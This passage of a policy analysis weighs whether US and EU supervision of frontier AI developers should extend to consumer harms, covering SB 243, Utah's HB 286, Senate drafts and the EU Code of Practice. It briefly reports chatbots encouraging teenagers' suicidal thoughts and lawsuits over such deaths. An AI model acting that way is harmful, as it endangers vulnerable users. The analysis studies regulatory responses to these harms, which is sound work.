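Under the FRONTIER Act, the Habib family could therefore still argue that ChatGPT was defective. A family relying on SB 243 would have a less certain claim, because that law singles out companion chatbots and the protection for general laws would not clearly cover it. The result would depend on whether a court saw SB 243 as a rule about the developer's conduct or about the service.

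The Senate draft is the hardest to judge. Stan reported that it would override state AI laws, which could mean every law about AI or only those on catastrophic risk. The unfair competition law would stay in force under either reading, but SB 243 would be overridden under the broader one.

### Child safety in Congress

President Trump has asked Congress to put child safety first. His December 2025 order was already softer on state child-safety protections than on other state AI laws, telling his advisers not to propose overriding those protections. Senator Ted Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

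In June, the White House also offered to support three online-safety measures if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to reduce certain harms to children; the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and appearance; and a federal system for checking users' ages. Free-speech groups objected. The deal would give children in every state some protection, including those whose legislatures have not acted, but Californians could lose the right to sue under SB 243 unless Congress wrote in an exemption.

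By mid-July, the House had passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*). AI legislation moved more slowly. In September, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. McDaniel (2026) found more lawmakers willing to regulate AI but little reason to expect a quick result (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

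## Whether supervision of frontier developers should extend to consumer harms

Congress has considered bills on chatbots and financial scams separately from its proposals on frontier safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Some legislators would rather treat these subjects together. Officials designed safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, government testing, limits on users and stop orders mainly for weapons and malware. The same duties and powers could cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, or a cloned voice used to defraud a pensioner of her savings. The alternative is to leave such harms to consumer law and the courts.

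### Who wants one system and who wants two

Utah came close to trying a single system for catastrophic risks and child safety. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced HB 286, which he drafted with advice from AI experts and child-safety groups, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. A January version of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and, if they ran a popular chatbot, another for child safety. Each plan would have had to explain how outsiders assessed the risks. Developers would have had 15 days to report either kind of incident and would have faced the same fines for both.

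The half of the bill on catastrophic risk used the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The other half covered harm to even one child, if a person who behaved as the chatbot did would be considered to have intentionally or recklessly caused injury or severe emotional distress.

The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and thought the bill "unfixable" (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). The bill had failed by 6 March, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that wording in Trump's December 2025 order suggested state child-safety laws might be spared. Fiefia's rules for children might therefore have fared better in a separate bill.

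Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would cover frontier developer supervision and consumer harms in one federal law, with different tools for each. Her draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users and regularly assess psychological, physical and financial harms, and would have the FTC set minimum safeguards, according to her summary in The Trichordist's *Meet the New AI Boss, Worse Than the Old Internet Boss*. Certain developers would separately submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, MeriTalk reported.

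Senator Ted Cruz is addressing catastrophic risks and consumer harms in separate bills. He is negotiating the Senate bill on catastrophic risks, and with the Democrat Brian Schatz he leads the CHATBOT Act, which would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products so that parents and other consumers could sue over harm, according to Reason (2025). Democrats have worked on both issues at the same time. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House member's proposal to make it easier to sue AI developers, made on the same day that Senator Maria Cantwell presented a framework for catastrophic risks.

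Consumer groups have not asked for a single system either. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits for advanced AI. They mentioned child chatbot rules only among "other important measures" that deserved attention.

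Microsoft's frontier safety framework covers only large-scale threats to national security or public safety, and it tracks weapons uplift, hacking and advanced autonomy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it low marks for coverage and said Microsoft should better justify leaving out persuasion, the omitted risk closest to consumer harm. A narrow framework does not prove that a company neglects consumer safety, which it can manage under other policies.

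### The case for extension

Supporters can point out that consumer harms are happening now, while nobody has publicly shown that an AI model helped cause a mass-casualty biological attack. It seems odd for inspectors to look for a possible catastrophe at a company while ignoring the families already suing it. But the urgency of a harm doesn't determine how best to address it. Deaths and frauds that have already happened leave victims who can sue and records that courts can examine. The main weakness of the courts is that they are slow. Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death lasted more than a year and ended without a ruling on what caused his death.

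A second argument is that the same controls inside a company can prevent both kinds of harm. The account reviews that catch someone disguising a weapons project could also identify a teenager whose messages have grown darker over three months. Both tasks need logs, trained staff and a manager who can delay a launch, and building these twice would be wasteful.

The work of preventing weapons misuse and consumer harms overlaps only partly, because the two need different responses. A model can refuse to help a would-be poisoner, but a refusal may leave someone in crisis worse off. That person needs a careful reply and a way to reach another person. The company therefore needs clinicians as well as virologists, and separate tests for each danger, even if one team keeps the records.

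Supporters also argue that voluntary action has fallen short. According to the September letter, voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That is a good reason to have binding rules for consumer harms, but governments can make such rules without extending frontier supervision, as California did with SB 243. The argument supports extension only where frontier duties would cover something that consumer law misses, such as a company's private test results.

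### The case against, and how far it holds

Opponents of extending supervision to consumer harms worry that reviewers would have too much to do. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter said they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, or roughly 7 to 20 per company. If the unit also supervised 300 chatbot makers, it would have about one person for every three companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) thinks a government could assess frontier developers itself because there are only about five of them.

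Time is also short. The EU Code treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, and a 30-day American review has only 21 or 22 working days, so testers would have to run any extra evaluations in parallel with the others. A government could hire separate specialists for this, since a psychologist who tests replies about self-harm would not otherwise be testing for help with nerve agents. It could not easily add senior officials to weigh the results, or developer staff in the last month before a launch, so it makes sense to keep routine consumer testing out of that month.

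Many consumer harms also come from products too small for the frontier rules to cover. The websites that San Francisco sued for undressing people in photographs did not need a model trained with 10^26 operations. Even HB 286 would not have covered most small products, because its child-safety duties applied only to large frontier developers that ran their own chatbots with at least a million monthly users. The bill would not have protected a child using a companion app that a start-up had built on another company's model.

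This is a strong objection to relying on frontier supervision alone, but a weaker one to extending it. ChatGPT has so many users that better controls at OpenAI could protect more children than rules for a hundred small apps. Legislators could base the scope of consumer duties on the number of users rather than training compute. Small operators would remain under general consumer law.

The Cato Institute opposes a broad duty of care, partly because nobody can fully know some harms until many people are using a model. It argues that developers learn from gradual release, and that a vague duty would leave them unsure whether their methods satisfied the latest court decisions. This is right for many consumer harms, and a developer can change a chatbot's replies much faster than a city can stop an epidemic. But gradual release only leads to a fix if the developer notices the problem and wants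 to fix it. The company may hold records of hundreds of sets of harmful conversations, of which each grieving family sees only one. A regulator that received those records early could find a pattern years before the first trial.

The most serious objection concerns free speech. Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, fears that an American review could start with cyber weapons and end with officials asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* describes how China began in 2022 by requiring platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for public AI services, and regulators later withheld approval until models also conformed to "core socialist values".

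He wrote in May 2026, before Trump's order, objecting to any compulsory review before release. Extending review to consumer harms would make the danger he describes much greater. Working attacks on a hospital's computers are a fairly narrow category, whereas advice about dieting, religion, medicine or a marriage is ordinary conversation, and almost any of it could distress someone. An official who could block a model for "harmful" advice would have a say in what hundreds of millions of people read.

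American courts would probably strike down much of such a system. Axios noted that they have already rejected many state laws on children's online safety for free-speech reasons. Legislators can reduce the conflict with free speech by regulating what a company does rather than which views its model may express. For example, they can require it to offer parental controls, refer people in crisis to a helpline or publish its test results. HB 286's phrase "severe emotional distress" was riskier, although the requirement of intentional or reckless behaviour would have excluded most honest but unwelcome answers.

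### Equal expected tolls, different tools

Suppose one danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and another kills 1,000 people every year. Both cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, since 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. If average deaths were all that mattered, governments should work equally hard on both and might as well use the same methods.

| | 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths | 1,000 deaths every year |
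|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a decade without deaths | 99% | None |
| Likely visible effect of halving the danger | None for centuries | 500 fewer deaths in a year |
| Compensation at $10 million per death | $10 trillion at once | $10 billion a year |

The steady toll of about 20 deaths a week lets investigators compare cases, try a remedy and count again. If a new safeguard cuts the yearly toll to 800, they will know within about a year, because chance alone would normally move the total by only about 30 either way. They can't learn this way from the rare catastrophe, because there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one (0.999^10 ≈ 0.99), whether the safeguards are excellent or useless. Officials therefore have to judge the danger in advance from tests and simulations, which is the purpose of government review before release.

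The harms also differ in how easily anyone can stop them. A developer can change a dangerous chatbot within days and prevent further deaths, but an engineered virus would keep spreading even after the developer switched off the model that helped make it.

Courts can compensate families for the steady toll, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and always has to pay $10 million for each death it causes. The steady toll of 1,000 deaths a year costs it $10 billion a year. After a catastrophe that killed a million people, it would owe $10 trillion but could pay at most $500 billion. If the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is also $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $500 million. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the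 way to give developers' other obligations consequences. For a catastrophe this large, however, liability would provide only about 5% of the incentive it should, so the law also has to act before the harm occurs.

The comparison depends on the 1-in-1,000 chance, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the average falls to 100 deaths a year and the steady toll deserves more attention. People who want officials to concentrate on catastrophes have to defend their estimate, while investigators can at least try to count the victims of fraud or chatbots.

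The choice of tool should depend on whether people can learn from, reverse and pay for the harm, whatever kind of product caused it. Insurance, lawsuits and routine reports can handle much of the harm from AI-assisted break-ins at ordinary companies, even though the AI is used as a weapon, because these break-ins are now frequent enough to study. Those tools may work less well for a consumer product such as a chatbot, because a faulty update that reaches a billion users on one day could do widespread harm before anyone counted the first cases.

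### Where the EU Code drew the line

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories always to assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they are given to consider include public mental health, child sexual abuse images and non-consensual intimate images.

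The list is short partly because of how the AI Act defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread widely. The Code adds features that count towards a risk being systemic, such as harm that moves faster than the response to it, is hard to reverse, or is of a kind that a few people can inflict on many.

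An engineered virus has nearly all of these features. Sexual deepfakes do not meet the first condition, because small specialised programs can make them. A chatbot's effect on mental health is a closer case. The effect grows with the number of users, but GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many suits against OpenAI, is no longer near the frontier. Harmful manipulation is on the compulsory list, but the Code describes it as targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, so the manipulation of one lonely teenager would probably not count.

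*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over this choice between drafters who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The paper calls the result a compromise, but notes that the four specified risks barely mention fundamental rights. It also identifies some overlap between the manipulation entry and the Digital Services Act, the law under which the Commission opened its case over Grok. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* reports that the second draft already included child abuse content among the "other risks".

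*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) draws a similar boundary, treating weapons uplift and loss of control as risks inherent to advanced general-purpose models and absent from narrower AI systems. That is a sensible reason for special supervision of frontier developers, but it does not settle how much attention the other harms deserve.

The Code requires signatories to report a much wider range of harms than the listed risks they must test for in advance. They must report even one person's death, or serious harm to someone's mental health, if they have good reason to suspect that their model led to it, directly or indirectly. If a chatbot contributed to a French teenager's suicide, the developer could have a duty to report the death even if it had never treated suicide as a systemic risk. The wider reporting duty makes sense because a single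 death can reveal a problem that developers did not test for.

The chairs' own advice could weaken this arrangement. They asked the Commission to state that it would read the obligations as covering only risks specific to the frontier. If the Commission also applied that reading to incident reports, a developer could argue that an individual suicide was outside the rules.

### Where the Senate draft drew the line

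The duty of care that Senate negotiators are considering is narrower, covering only "catastrophic risks", according to Rozen's (2026) Reuters report, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. One aide's examples included using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test for those weapons risks and for sophisticated cyberattacks. None of this would give parents a new legal claim if a chatbot harmed their child.

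Three days later, Rozen described a power for the Commerce Secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test their products (Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). She could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Limiting the duty to catastrophic risks also limits this power. The auditors could look for a few specific dangers, whereas a duty covering every harm to a user would let them investigate almost any answer a chatbot gave.

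Blackburn's duty covers foreseeable harm to users, which would include harm to a suicidal teenager. It might not by itself cover an attack on a hospital by criminals using the model, because the hospital is not a user, so she would need the separate testing programme to deal with that. Her draft would let states pass more protective laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Senate negotiators, by contrast, want to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. If they extended both their duty and that restriction to consumer harms, families could lose state protections in exchange for a federal duty whose meaning was still unsettled.

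Neither version is close to becoming law. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Trump has said existing powers are enough.

### Which tools carry over

Classified testing should be limited to weapons and hacking. The NSA keeps its test tasks secret partly because they might teach attackers something, but a set of conversations in which users hint at suicide would teach nobody to do harm. Public tests would also let doctors and parents debate the right answers, which is necessary because the clinicians who graded OpenAI's replies often disagreed. Testers could publish most of the questions and keep the rest private, so that developers couldn't train a model on the whole test. Fraud is a partial exception,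 because criminals could use a detailed account of a company's detection rules to avoid them.

Limits on who may use a model apply only partly to consumer harms. Developers check whether users of hacking tools have a professional need, but most consumer services should be open to any adult, so developers need to check only age. Family accounts would let parents set limits without officials approving users, though age checks can force adults to hand over identity documents for an ordinary conversation. Some functions, such as altering photographs to undress strangers, should be blocked for everyone, including trusted partners.

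Safety frameworks also work well for consumer harms, provided that they cover those harms separately. HB 286 handled this sensibly by requiring a separate child protection plan and a published summary of the child-safety assessment before a developer put a new model into its chatbot. The developer would have to set measurable targets and could not quietly lower them, but officials would not approve the model or its answers. A regulator could require such plans from the operator of any chatbot with more than, say, a million users, regardless of who trained the underlying model.

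Audits can also be used for consumer harms, and are in some ways easier there. Suppose a company reports that 91% of its chatbot's replies in difficult conversations meet its standard. An auditor who grades a random sample of 1,000 replies can check that figure to within about two percentage points. No similar sample could show that a model will never help someone make a weapon. To grade the conversations, the auditor would need clinical advice and strict rules to protect users' privacy. For a small app, an annual audit might cost more than the business earns, so occasional checks by a consumer agency would be more practical.

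Incident reports would add the most, because they would give regulators the early evidence that courts lack. But the frontier threshold of 50 casualties would exclude harms that happen to one person at a time, and no agency could read a report on every ChatGPT user who shows signs of suicidal planning. Developers could report suspected deaths and serious injuries individually, as the EU Code requires, and give totals for everything else. Developers often won't know that a user has died, so families need a way to report directly. HB 286 would have allowed Utah to create one, and Blackburn's draft includes a channel for consumers, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*.

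Of the powers used to supervise frontier developers, stop orders are the least suited to consumer harms. Withdrawing an entire model would also take it away from people it helps, and would give officials the power over speech that Loesel fears. A narrower change is usually enough, such as Character.AI's limits on under-18s or X's limits on Grok's image editing, and judges can order such changes under consumer law. If a faulty update began endangering children, a judge could order the company to restore the previous version within days, and the service could keep running while the court examined the evidence.
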